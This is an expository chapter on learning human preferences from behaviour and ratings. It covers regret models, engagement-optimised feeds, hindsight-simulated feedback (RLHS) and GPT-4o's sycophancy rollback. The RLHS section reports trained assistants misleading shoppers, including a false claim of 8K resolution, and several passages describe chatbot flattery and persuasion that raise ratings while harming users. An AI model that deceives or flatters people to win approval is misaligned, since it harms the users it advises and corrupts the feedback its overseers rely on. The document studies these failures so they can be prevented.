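The regret model requires raters to recognise good behaviour, so they must know roughly what the best course would be. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less plausible when raters have less expertise. They designed their map so that the best route was hard to find from most squares, and regret still fitted better than partial return. But the raters had driven the van themselves and passed a test on the rules. Someone comparing two surgical techniques or two proofs may have no idea which is closer to success.

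A mistaken rater can make a learner draw the wrong conclusion about her wishes. Suppose she wrongly believes that the road ahead of the direct van is closed, so that it will have to go back and take another four-step route. She thinks it is six steps from the goal, which makes V* at the end of its clip 4 instead of 8. By her reckoning the direct clip has a regret of 4 and the wandering clip a regret of 2, and she prefers the wandering one 88 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes she knows the map will look for something she dislikes about the direct route. (A system that can influence what raters expect can also exploit this.)

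*SP3O* (2026) proposes a less demanding model, in which the rater needs to understand only how the system she is watching tends to behave. She can pick that up from the clips and imagine what the system will do next. If she expects the wandering van to take eight more steps and the direct one to take two, the gap between the clips grows from 2 to 6. Her answer then depends on how she expects this van to behave, so learning from it requires knowing whose behaviour she had in mind.

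In the van example, arriving is worth a fixed 10. When a clip shows Mira practising so that she can play a sonata, even a rater who knows the best way to reach that goal can only predict how good reaching it will be. V* at the end of the clip therefore includes anticipated satisfaction, along with any errors in forecasting it. The regret model adds this forecast to the effort visible in the clip, and a single comparison reveals only the difference between two such sums. If the model is right, a developer can separate the forecast from the effort by choosing which clips to compare. Comparing two clips that start and end in the same situation but involve different amounts of work shows how much the rater minds the work. Comparing two clips with equal work but different endings shows how much better the rater expects one ending to be, after allowing for the effort still to come.

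## Feeds trained on engagement

Unlike raters who compare clips, who know that someone wants their judgement, the people whose behaviour trains a social media feed are mostly just using it. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter's ranking algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement with a tweet, including replying, retweeting and lingering for at least two minutes. Ranking by such predictions treats engagement as a sign that the user wants to see the content.

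Staying on a feed takes so little effort that it is weak evidence of value. Tom's hard journey to the concert raised the probability that he valued it highly from 0.5 to 0.94. If the journey had taken no effort, his going would have raised it only to 0.53. Swiping to the next video takes almost no effort, and when videos play automatically, stopping takes more effort than continuing. Twenty swipes would still raise the probability that a user values the feed highly to 0.92 if each were a separate, considered choice, but people often keep swiping without considering whether to stop.

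### An impulsive system and a reflective one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the problem to a party where a guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might take this as a reason to refill the bowl, but the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach. They model a user as having an impulsive system and a reflective one, and treat the reflective system's preferences as what the user actually wants.

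Each item in the feed appeals to the impulsive system with probability p, in which case the user continues to the next item without thinking about leaving. Otherwise the reflective system decides whether to stay. Its interest continues after each item with probability q, and while it lasts, items are worth v̄ on average. Every item also takes time that would be worth W to the user if spent on something else.

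We can work out the length of a session in two parts. The reflective system wants at least one item, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − q) items. Each gives the user a net utility of v̄ − W. Once her interest has run out, she leaves at the first item that doesn't appeal to the impulsive system. She therefore sees another p + p² + p³ + …, or p/(1 − p), items on average, and each costs her W. Expected session length T and utility S are

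E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective system also decides whether to open the feed. If E[S] is negative, the user does not open it, and both quantities are 0.

Suppose v̄ is 2 and W is 1 for Mira, and a platform tries two changes to her feed. One makes it stickier by raising p, and the other makes it more interesting by raising q.

| Feed | p | q | Items she wants | Further items | Session length | Utility |
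|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Stickier | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More interesting | 0.5 | 0.875 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen her sessions from 6 items to 9, but the sticky feed leaves her worse off and the interesting one leaves her better off. The platform cannot distinguish the two changes by session length. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform aims only to make users happy, so its mistake comes from how it interprets behaviour, and removing advertising would not correct it.

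If the platform keeps raising p because sessions are getting longer, they will reach 10 items when p is 5/6. Mira's utility is then 0. Any further increase in p makes it negative, and she stops opening the feed. Engagement rises steadily and then drops to zero, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

The same thing can happen without any change to the feed. W depends on how much effort the alternative takes, so leaving the cello out might raise W from 1 to 1.2. The sticky feed would then have a utility of 5 × 0.8 − 4 × 1.2 = −0.8, and Mira would give it up.

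### When longer sessions are better for the user

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than another available feed, there are only two possible reasons. It may be stickier than the best feed, or it may hold her interest longer with items of lower value. The second can happen even if the impulsive system plays no part. Suppose Mira wants to fix a slipping tuning peg. Two concise videos worth 4 each would give her a net utility of 6, while eight padded ones worth 1.5 each would give her 4. The padded series gets four times the engagement because it takes longer to give her the information she wanted.

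Engagement is a good guide to utility when no content is very sticky and all of it has roughly the same value. If p never exceeds 0.1, v̄ always lies within 0.1 of 2, and a session on the best feed lasts 5 items, then by the theorem, maximising engagement loses at most about 1.2 out of a utility of roughly 5.

Stickiness isn't always harmful, because sticky items may also be more enjoyable. Suppose q is 0.8 and v̄ is 1.6 + 0.8p. Mira's utility is then 3 at p = 0, rises to 4 at p = 0.5, and falls to 0 at about p = 0.87. Over the same range, her sessions keep getting longer, from 5 items to more than 11. Increasing engagement would therefore help Mira up to a point, but a platform that measured only engagement couldn't tell when to stop.

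A platform could use a modest number of surveys to check whether to trust its much larger store of engagement data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users about a session when it ends and checking whether they rate longer sessions higher. On Mira's sticky feed, the expected utility of a session is 1 however long it lasts, because the extra items are as likely to be unwanted as wanted. On the interesting feed, it rises from 1 for a one-item session to about 6.5 for a nine-item session. The survey answers would have the usual faults of remembered value, though, and the unwanted items all come at the end, where they would influence memory most.

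A platform can also learn from how users respond to changes in the interface. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item that has little value but doesn't hook the user or satisfy her interest. If one item in ten is such a break, with a value of 0, Mira's utility on the sticky feed rises from 1 to about 1.9. On the interesting feed it falls from 7 to 6.3, because the breaks mostly waste her time. If many users leave when a break appears, the platform can infer that they had stopped wanting to be there. Automatic play has the opposite effect, and a type of video that gains unusually many views from it is probably sticky.

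Offering a choice of videos makes the user stop and decide, but each thumbnail is another chance to hook her. If each independently has a 0.2 probability of doing so, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.67 with five thumbnails and 0.89 with ten. More options also make her more likely to find something good. A platform that chooses the number of options to maximize engagement will tend to offer more than is best for her, although Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which it offers fewer.

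### Taking the feed away

Researchers can test whether people are better off without a feed by observing what happens when they stop using it. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online overall, so they did not simply move to other sites. They watched more television alone and saw more of their family and friends. Their subjective well-being rose, their political views became less polarised, and they knew less about the news.

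After four weeks without Facebook, these people used it much less, and wanted less money to give it up, than they otherwise would have. That amount of money is a decision utility in the terms used here, and economists often use it to measure the benefit of a free product. Allcott and colleagues infer that such measures may overstate the benefit.

Higher well-being does not prove that deactivation was good for people, because they also knew less about the news before an election and might not feel that loss. The later fall in use has two plausible explanations. People may have found that their evenings without Facebook were better than they expected, so that W was higher than they had thought, or they may have lost the habit.

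In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) found evidence of habit in an experiment with two interventions. The experiment took place in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, according to the same economists' 2026 policy brief, also titled *Digital addiction*. One intervention paid people for a limited time to use social media less, and they continued to use it less after the payments ended. The other let people limit their own future screen time, which reduced their use substantially. People who always used their phones exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason to set such limits.

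Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. If that were the unwanted share of Mira's session, and she still wanted 5 items, she would see about 7.2 items and p would be about 0.69. The comparison is rough because the economists' model, unlike Kleinberg's, also includes habits. The estimate also implies that most use does not result from self-control problems, so a designer who treated all scrolling as compulsive would usually be wrong.

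The experiment casts doubt on Kleinberg's assumption that the reflective system correctly foresees what will happen once the feed is open. People seemed partly unaware of their self-control problems and inattentive to how habits form. If the feed's p is really 0.85 but Mira believes it is 0.8, she will keep opening it because she expects to gain 1, but she will lose about 0.7 each time. Abrupt quitting should then be rarer than the model predicts, and continued use is even weaker evidence that a feed is worth having.

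### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

Removing a whole platform doesn't show whether its ranking is at fault. Milli and colleagues examined the ranking separately by asking 806 Twitter users about individual tweets over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm chose for each person while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

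Twitter's own experiments had shown that its algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. But when users rated how much they wanted to see tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the recent ones and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. They left readers angrier and more anxious, but also somewhat happier. The algorithm seems to have favoured whatever provoked a reaction, although Milli and colleagues had expected it to favour content that made people feel good, since the company wants them to come back.

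They then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much as before towards the other side. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem.

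The simulation could choose only from those twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected, so a platform with millions to choose from might get different results. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit also covers one algorithm at one time, and Twitter, now X, may have changed it since. The comparison with recent tweets may understate the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm had for years influenced which accounts people followed.

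### Estimating value from signals that people mean

Platforms have little survey data but a lot of data on behaviour, so several methods use a small amount of trusted evidence to interpret the rest. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) represent value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if she doesn't. They estimate the probability that V is 1 given everything she did with the item. To connect behaviour with value, they choose an "anchor", a behaviour whose meaning they assume. For Twitter notifications, the anchor was pressing "See less often", and they assumed that nobody does this to a notification she values.

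As a simplified example, suppose people press the button on 2 per cent of the notifications they don't value and never on those they do. If they press it on 0.1 per cent of the notifications they replied to, then 0.1/2, or 5 per cent, of those were unwanted and 95 per cent were valued. The platform can calculate this without deciding how many points a reply should be worth.

The calculation goes wrong if the 2 per cent rate depends on what people have already done. Suppose they press the button on 1.4 per cent of the notifications they clicked. A rate of 2 per cent would imply that they valued only 30 per cent of those notifications. But people often click to find out what a notification is about and then decide they don't want it. If they press the button on 4 per cent of the unwanted notifications they click, they valued 65 per cent. With real data, the researchers' first full model left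 out the link between clicking and pressing the button, and put the probability that a user valued a clicked notification at 0.32. Including the link raised it to 0.65.

The corrected model used three days of data on all notifications of this kind to estimate the probability that a user valued a notification. The estimate was 0.77 if she watched its video, 0.84 if she followed its link and 0.93 if she replied. Spending a long time in the app was good evidence of value if the notification had brought her there (0.91), but not if she was already using the app (0.64).

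Besides the anchor, these figures depend on an assumption about which notifications users value. Milli and colleagues compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They used this comparison to estimate how people behave with notifications they value, but warn that the method is rough, because an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them without providing more value. They judged the results by whether the behaviours came out in a sensible order, and left comparison with users' survey answers for later. Lingering for more than 12 seconds had a probability of 0.95, higher than replying, which is suspect because people also linger on things they can't look away from, and someone hooked on a feed is unlikely to stop and press "See less often".

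Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look for evidence in when people return after a session. They use a temporal point process, a model of how likely an event is at each moment given the events before it. Suppose a session leaves Mira with an impulse to check the feed again, which halves every hour, and satisfaction with what she found, which halves every week. Both make her more likely to return. After a day the impulse has halved 24 times and practically vanished, so her visits after that mostly reflect satisfaction. A platform could then favour the content that tends to precede those later visits.

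Return visits should be better evidence of satisfaction than session length, because opening an app is more deliberate than failing to close it. They are still an imperfect measure. Habits can last for weeks, as the paid reductions in use suggest, and a notification can trigger "wanting" without "liking". Mira might also return more often during a lonely month because her alternatives are worse, even though the feed hasn't changed.

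A platform must also experiment to learn what people value, and how much it experiments depends on what it counts as success. Suppose everyone gets a value of 1 from a popular type of video and clicks on it 90 per cent of the time. One person in ten gets a value of 5 from a niche type and always clicks on it, while the rest get nothing from it and never click. Showing one niche video to a new user has an expected value of 0.5, which is 0.5 less than showing a popular one. Her response reveals whether she is a fan, and if she is, the platform can give her an extra 4 on every later video. Averaged over all users, the gain is 0.4 a video, which makes up for the initial loss within two more videos.

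A platform that counts clicks would judge the same trial differently. Showing the niche video lowers the chance of a click from 0.9 to 0.1. Finding a fan raises her chance of clicking on later videos from 0.9 to 1, but averaged over all users the gain is only 0.01 a video, so it takes 80 more videos to make up for that loss. If users might leave before then, the platform will keep showing everyone the popular type and never collect the data that would show what the fans were missing.

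### Aspirations and paternalism

People may say in a survey what they would like to enjoy rather than what they do enjoy. Someone can keep a documentary on her list for months, watch comedies every night and be right to prefer the comedies. Kleinberg's model excludes this possibility because it defines what the user wants as whatever the reflective system prefers. A platform that replaced the comedies with documentaries because of her survey answers would overrule her choices in favour of an ideal she may not want to live up to after a day at work.

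Such answers are more likely when people describe their tastes in general than when they judge something in front of them. The participants in the Twitter audit had just read the tweets they were rating, and their answers weren't especially high-minded. Their preferred feeds contained less criticism of their own side but no less criticism of the other side. This suggests that they were reporting what they liked. It also shows that a feed can satisfy stated preferences and still be bad for political life.

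Paternalism is a weaker objection to tools that people choose for themselves. A person who sets a limit on her screen time is restricting her own later choices, and the tool can let her change her mind. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend removing everything that keeps users on a platform. A platform has to put items in some order, and an order that maximises engagement also favours one of the user's inclinations over another. It seems reasonable to let the user say which inclination she wants the platform to favour, and to ask again once she has tried the result.

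Whether people use such controls depends partly on how much effort they take. If the setting is four menus deep, Mira's leaving it unchanged doesn't show that she is content with her feed, just as her next swipe doesn't show that she wants another video. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) is about controls in ordinary language, which could reduce that effort. Mira could ask for fewer videos on evenings when she means to practise. Whether she kept or cancelled that request the next day would be better evidence of what she wants than the length of her session.

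## Assistants trained on ratings before and after the outcome

When Mira asks a chatbot which cello case to buy, she can rate its answer at once, but she won't know whether the advice was good until she has used the case for a few weeks. Developers usually collect the early rating because it is quick and cheap. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on such ratings rewards an assistant for misleading people. Mira's rating depends on how well she expects the purchase to turn out, and the assistant can often raise her expectations more easily than it can find her a better case.

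They propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which a rater sees a simulated outcome of the advice before judging it.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues write U for a person's utility after a conversation, which is her discounted return from then on. It depends on the state of the world, s, such as whether the case fits her cello. It also depends on what the conversation has left in her mind, z, because that affects what she does next. In slightly simplified notation, they define two estimates of U:

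foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b is what the person believes about the world after the conversation, and P is what a simulator predicts from its own information, w. An assistant's words can change b, but they can't change P if the designers leave the conversation out of w. The words then affect the hindsight value only through what the person decides to do.

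Suppose Mira wants an online cello course. A thorough one would be worth 6 to her and a glossy one 3. If the assistant describes both honestly, she expects those values and takes the thorough course. If it overpraises the glossy course, she expects that course to be worth 9 and takes it instead.

| Source of the score | Honest advice, thorough course | Overpraise, glossy course |
|---|---|---|
| Mira's expectation | 6 | 9 |
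| Simulator that overrates both courses by 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Simulator that overrates only the glossy course, by 4 | 6 | 7 |
| What she actually gets | 6 | 3 |

Immediate ratings reward the overpraise. The simulator that makes the same error about both courses does not reward it, which fits Liang and colleagues' argument that an inaccurate simulator can still help. The other simulator is just as independent of the conversation but also rewards overpraise, because the assistant scores more if Mira takes the glossy course and only overpraise will persuade her to take it. A simulator therefore has to rank the options correctly as well as be independent of the advice.

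### Training on simulated shoppers

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a program makes up three products, such as televisions. Each has a price and a description that confirms, denies or omits each of eight features. The assistant, a shop's chatbot, sees the prices and descriptions. The customer, played by the language model Llama-3.1-70B, has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and has to ask the assistant about it. After the conversation, the customer decides what to buy, if anything.

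In the hindsight version, the simulator then reveals whether the purchase met the requirement. The ordinary version skips this step. In both, the large model compares conversations with two shops' chatbots and picks the more satisfactory service. For each task, the researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train a smaller assistant, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B. They tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which first fits a reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the assistant directly from the comparisons.

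The raters were simulated in both versions, so what the paper calls RLHF used no human feedback in training. To check the simulated raters, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 per cent of the time. Ten scenarios are not many, however, since a judge that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match all ten about once in 18 attempts.

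The researchers scored outcomes with a formula for "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and the other 0.77.

After PPO training on immediate ratings, Llama-2-7B received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. A version trained with DPO told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the product information did not specify it. PPO training with hindsight lowered the average rating to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small assistant's own model replaced the large one as the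 simulator.

Both kinds of training used only shopping conversations, but the effects extended beyond shopping. On the TrustLLM questions designed to detect made-up answers, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

### Two hundred people and a pretend purchase

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people recruited online, using ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used the assistant trained on immediate ratings and ten used the one trained with hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked the assistant about the product's features or price, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The researchers measured regret by whether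 buyers then chose to keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) | Trained with hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who had only the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the assistants. Those ratings were correlated with people's true utility for the assistant trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the other. Honest answers seem to have made the immediate ratings more informative.

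The differences in hindsight ratings and utility are far too large to attribute to chance variation between participants. But the researchers generated the assistants' replies in advance, for only ten scenarios, so the study's sample of advice was much more limited than its sample of people.

The participants never used a real product, either. The median participant finished in just under five minutes. She received a requirement she may not have cared about, then learned whether an imaginary product met it. Her second rating was therefore a response to that fact rather than a report of experienced value, such as how much she enjoyed watching the television that winter. Ratings made after real purchases would measure more, though memory would distort them.

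The utility formula counts price but not effort. Suppose two cello cases meet Mira's requirement. One costs £200 but she has to collect it from across the city, and the other costs £220 including delivery. The formula gives them scores of 1 and 0.91. Even if she would pay £50 to avoid the journey, an assistant that maximised this score would recommend the £200 case. The formula also leaves out the time she spends questioning the assistant.

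### What one simulated outcome can hide

A customer who learns only about the product she bought may never find out what the assistant left out. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, two dishwashers have the adjustable racks a customer needs, one at $950 and one at $770. An assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. It met her requirement, so she had no reason to complain, although by the formula its utility was only 0.81. The researchers use the term "partial hindsight" for ratings made with knowledge of only the purchased product. They also tested "oracle" hindsight, in which the rater receives the full information, and found that it brought ratings and utility closer together, but outside a simulation few people can find out about every option they didn't take.

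Luck also causes difficulty here, as it does when raters judge a gamble in a clip by its result. Suppose insuring Mira's cello costs £100 a year, and the cello would suffer £2,000 of damage in one year out of ten. Going without insurance leaves her £100 better off in nine years out of ten and £1,900 worse off in the other, an average loss of £100 a year. If raters see one simulated year and judge by its result, 90 per cent will prefer the advice not to insure. A reward model fitted to their comparisons will score that advice about 2.2 higher than the advice to insure, since ln(0.9/0.1) is about 2.2. Hindsight value is an average over possible outcomes, so showing raters many simulated years together would help.

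The simulation must also run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after N steps, the estimated difference in value between two pieces of advice is off by at most γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. This bound is a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference. If each step is a week and γ is 0.9, the error is at most 31 per cent of that difference for a ten-week simulation and less than 1 per cent for a one-year simulation. If γ is 0.99, those limits are 90 and 59 per cent. A few weeks of hindsight may be enough to judge the purchase of a television, but the effects of changing career last much longer.

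### Flattery and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

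OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

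This is evidence from real use that a system can please people in the moment and still be worse for them. It doesn't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up data, because OpenAI made several changes at once and its account gives no figures for their separate effects. The company still considers such data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky.

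Experiments show that people rate flattery highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. According to their 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

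Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the conversations about real conflicts, they were 13 per cent more inclined to use the flattering chatbot again. They also felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. A developer who trained on their ratings would therefore have favoured the chatbot that made reconciliation less likely.

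The comparison chatbot disapproved of the user, so the experiments compared approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. No one could establish who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments measured intentions minutes after the conversation, not whether friendships recovered.

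Flattery can raise a rating without any false claim about a product, because people enjoy hearing that they were right. Simulated hindsight would discourage flattery only if the simulation included its consequences, such as a friend who stops calling. Liang and colleagues' raters also judge the conversation and its outcome together, so a charming conversation could still improve their opinion of mediocre advice.

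### Following users for weeks

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, contacted people again to find out what happened after they received advice. Most of the 2,302 participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent of participants answered further questions.

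Among those who sought advice, 75.6 per cent said they followed it, as did 59.5 per cent of the control group, whose chatbot had no instructions to advise them. More than 60 per cent followed even the highest-stakes advice, as judged by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. Yet people who received personal advice ended up with no greater well-being than those who talked about hobbies.

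An assistant rewarded whenever people follow its advice would learn to persuade, whether or not the advice helped them. Luettgau and colleagues found that giving the chatbot personal information about participants raised the proportion who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. These participants also reported higher well-being than those who received less personal advice, so persuasion and benefit may sometimes go together. But the trial covered only one conversation per person, and general well-being is a coarse measure, since good advice about a sore back might help someone without changing how she rates her life.

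Advice also lowered well-being temporarily, perhaps because problems are less pleasant to discuss than hobbies. By contrast, *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot raised momentary well-being more than journaling did, especially when the topic was negative. Whether a conversation seems to help depends on what people would otherwise have been doing. An assistant trained to improve people's mood by the end of a conversation might learn to change the subject from Mira's debts to her cello.

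In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who used it for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels on these measures.

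The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of topic, but participants chose how long they talked. Long conversations may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked for longer. On average, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, as did socialising. Because every participant used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

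Repeated use can also change the ratings. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. Some models had access to earlier conversations or the person's survey answers, and others had no personal information. Repeated exposure affected how competent, useful and close the model seemed more than personalisation did. A higher rating on the fifth day than on the first may therefore reflect familiarity rather than better advice.

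### The cost of waiting for real outcomes

A developer could avoid the need for an accurate simulator by training on what happens to users, but real outcomes take time. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. At that rate, a report on how advice turned out after six months would be about advice from a model two or three updates old. A simulator can produce an outcome immediately, and can produce a hundred outcomes of the same advice.

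Many users will never report back. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) covered a longer period than the British trial. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, and about a year later reached only 439 of them, or 37 per cent. The researchers applied a statistical correction for selective drop-out, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left.

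Suppose half of 1,000 users would rate their outcome 5 and half would rate it 2, for an average of 3.5. If 60 per cent of the satisfied users reply but only 15 per cent of the disappointed users do, the developer receives 375 ratings with an average of 4.4. Training on those ratings could favour advice that drives unhappy users away, because the average rises when they don't reply.

The hardest problem is deciding how much of an outcome to attribute to one conversation. If Mira is happier a month after asking for career advice, the advice may have helped, or she may have had a good month with the orchestra. Developers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning many users to different versions of an assistant. If one version raises happiness a month later by 0.1 on a ten-point scale, and scores have a standard deviation of 2, detecting the difference with the usual 80 per cent power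 takes about 6,300 people per group. If immediate ratings differ by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, about 63 people per group are enough.

Even then, the comparison shows only which version is better on average, not which conversations helped, let alone which sentences. Training on immediate ratings, by contrast, gives every rated reply its own score. Narrower questions reduce this difficulty. Mira's answers about whether the cello case still suits her, and how much trouble it is to carry, can be traced to the purchase more reliably than her answer about how happy she is.

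Developers could also use a small number of real outcomes to check a simulator that supplies most of the training data. They could follow up with a random sample of users, pay them to reply, and compare the users' reports with the simulator's predictions for each kind of advice. If people who took the glossy course were much less satisfied than predicted, the developers could correct the simulator before using it to train another assistant. For career advice, they might have to wait years to make the comparison.

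## Learning separate reward functions for liking, wanting and approving

Mira's purchase of a cello case, the rating she gives the advice that day and her report a month later may conflict with one another. A system trained on only one of them can't account for the conflict. Some AI safety researchers have proposed learning three reward functions for each person, one each for what the person likes, wants and approves of, and then combining them. They take the first two terms from Berridge's work on "liking" and "wanting". They use "approving" to mean judging that one should do something, because it serves one's goals or fits one's self-image.

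### Three kinds of preference and their evidence

The proposers argue that the three types are distinct because they can find an example of every combination. People like, want and approve of love. Addicts may want a drug that they neither like nor approve of. People enjoy and approve of many hobbies that they can rarely bring themselves to start, as Mira does with the cello. The proposers list work as something people approve of but neither like nor want. These examples show that nobody can work out one type from the other two, but the types may still be related. The proposers accept that approving of an activity may make it more pleasant.

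Each reward function would be learned from different data. To measure liking, researchers would record people's facial expressions or body language, or give them questionnaires, and convert the results into a number for each state. They would infer wanting by applying IRL to behaviour, and learn approving by asking people to rate a list of states. A household robot could film its owner in the living room, observe what she does there, and ask how much she approves of each state the room can be in.

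Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a poor match for "wanting" because it recovers decision utility, which reflects effort, anticipated satisfaction and any sense of duty as well as wanting. In the proposal's own example, people who don't want to work still go in every morning, so IRL would infer that they want to.

This scheme has no separate reward function for effort. The strain of practising may show on Mira's face, make her reluctant to start and make her approve less of spending an evening that way, so adding the three functions together could count the strain three times. The functions may also cover different periods. A facial expression reflects the present moment, but a rating of a state may include what the rater expects to follow, as it does when people compare clips of behaviour. Adding up such ratings over time will count the same future benefit more than once.

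### Three rules for combining the scores

The proposal combines the three functions using conditions from economics, voting theory and constitutional law, treating the functions rather like voters. Unanimity requires that if one state scores higher than another on all three functions, it also scores higher overall. A veto right lets approval, or a set of fundamental values, block an outcome. Inequality aversion keeps any one function from falling far behind the others.

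Let L, W and A be a state's scores for liking, wanting and approving. The simplest rule uses one function and ignores the rest. Using W describes how people act, and using A describes how they think they should act. A second rule penalises each score by the square of its distance from 100:

R = −(100 − L)² − (100 − W)² − (100 − A)²

A third rule has two thresholds:

- If the lowest of the three scores is below −5, R is that lowest score.
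- Otherwise, if A is below 0, R is A.
- Otherwise, R is the average of the three.

The proposers apply these rules to Bob, who is on a diet but has a sweet tooth. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| State | L | W | A | Squared rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees sugar and eats it | 8 | 9 | −6 | −27,981 | −6 |
| Sees sugar and refuses it | −2 | −4 | 8 | −29,684 | 0.67 |
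| Never sees sugar | 1 | 0 | 4 | −29,017 | 1.67 |

Wanting alone and the squared rule favour eating the sugar, and approval alone favours refusing it. The threshold rule favours Bob never seeing the sugar, as in the proposers' version. An assistant that followed this rule would put the biscuits away so that Bob felt neither the craving nor the guilt.

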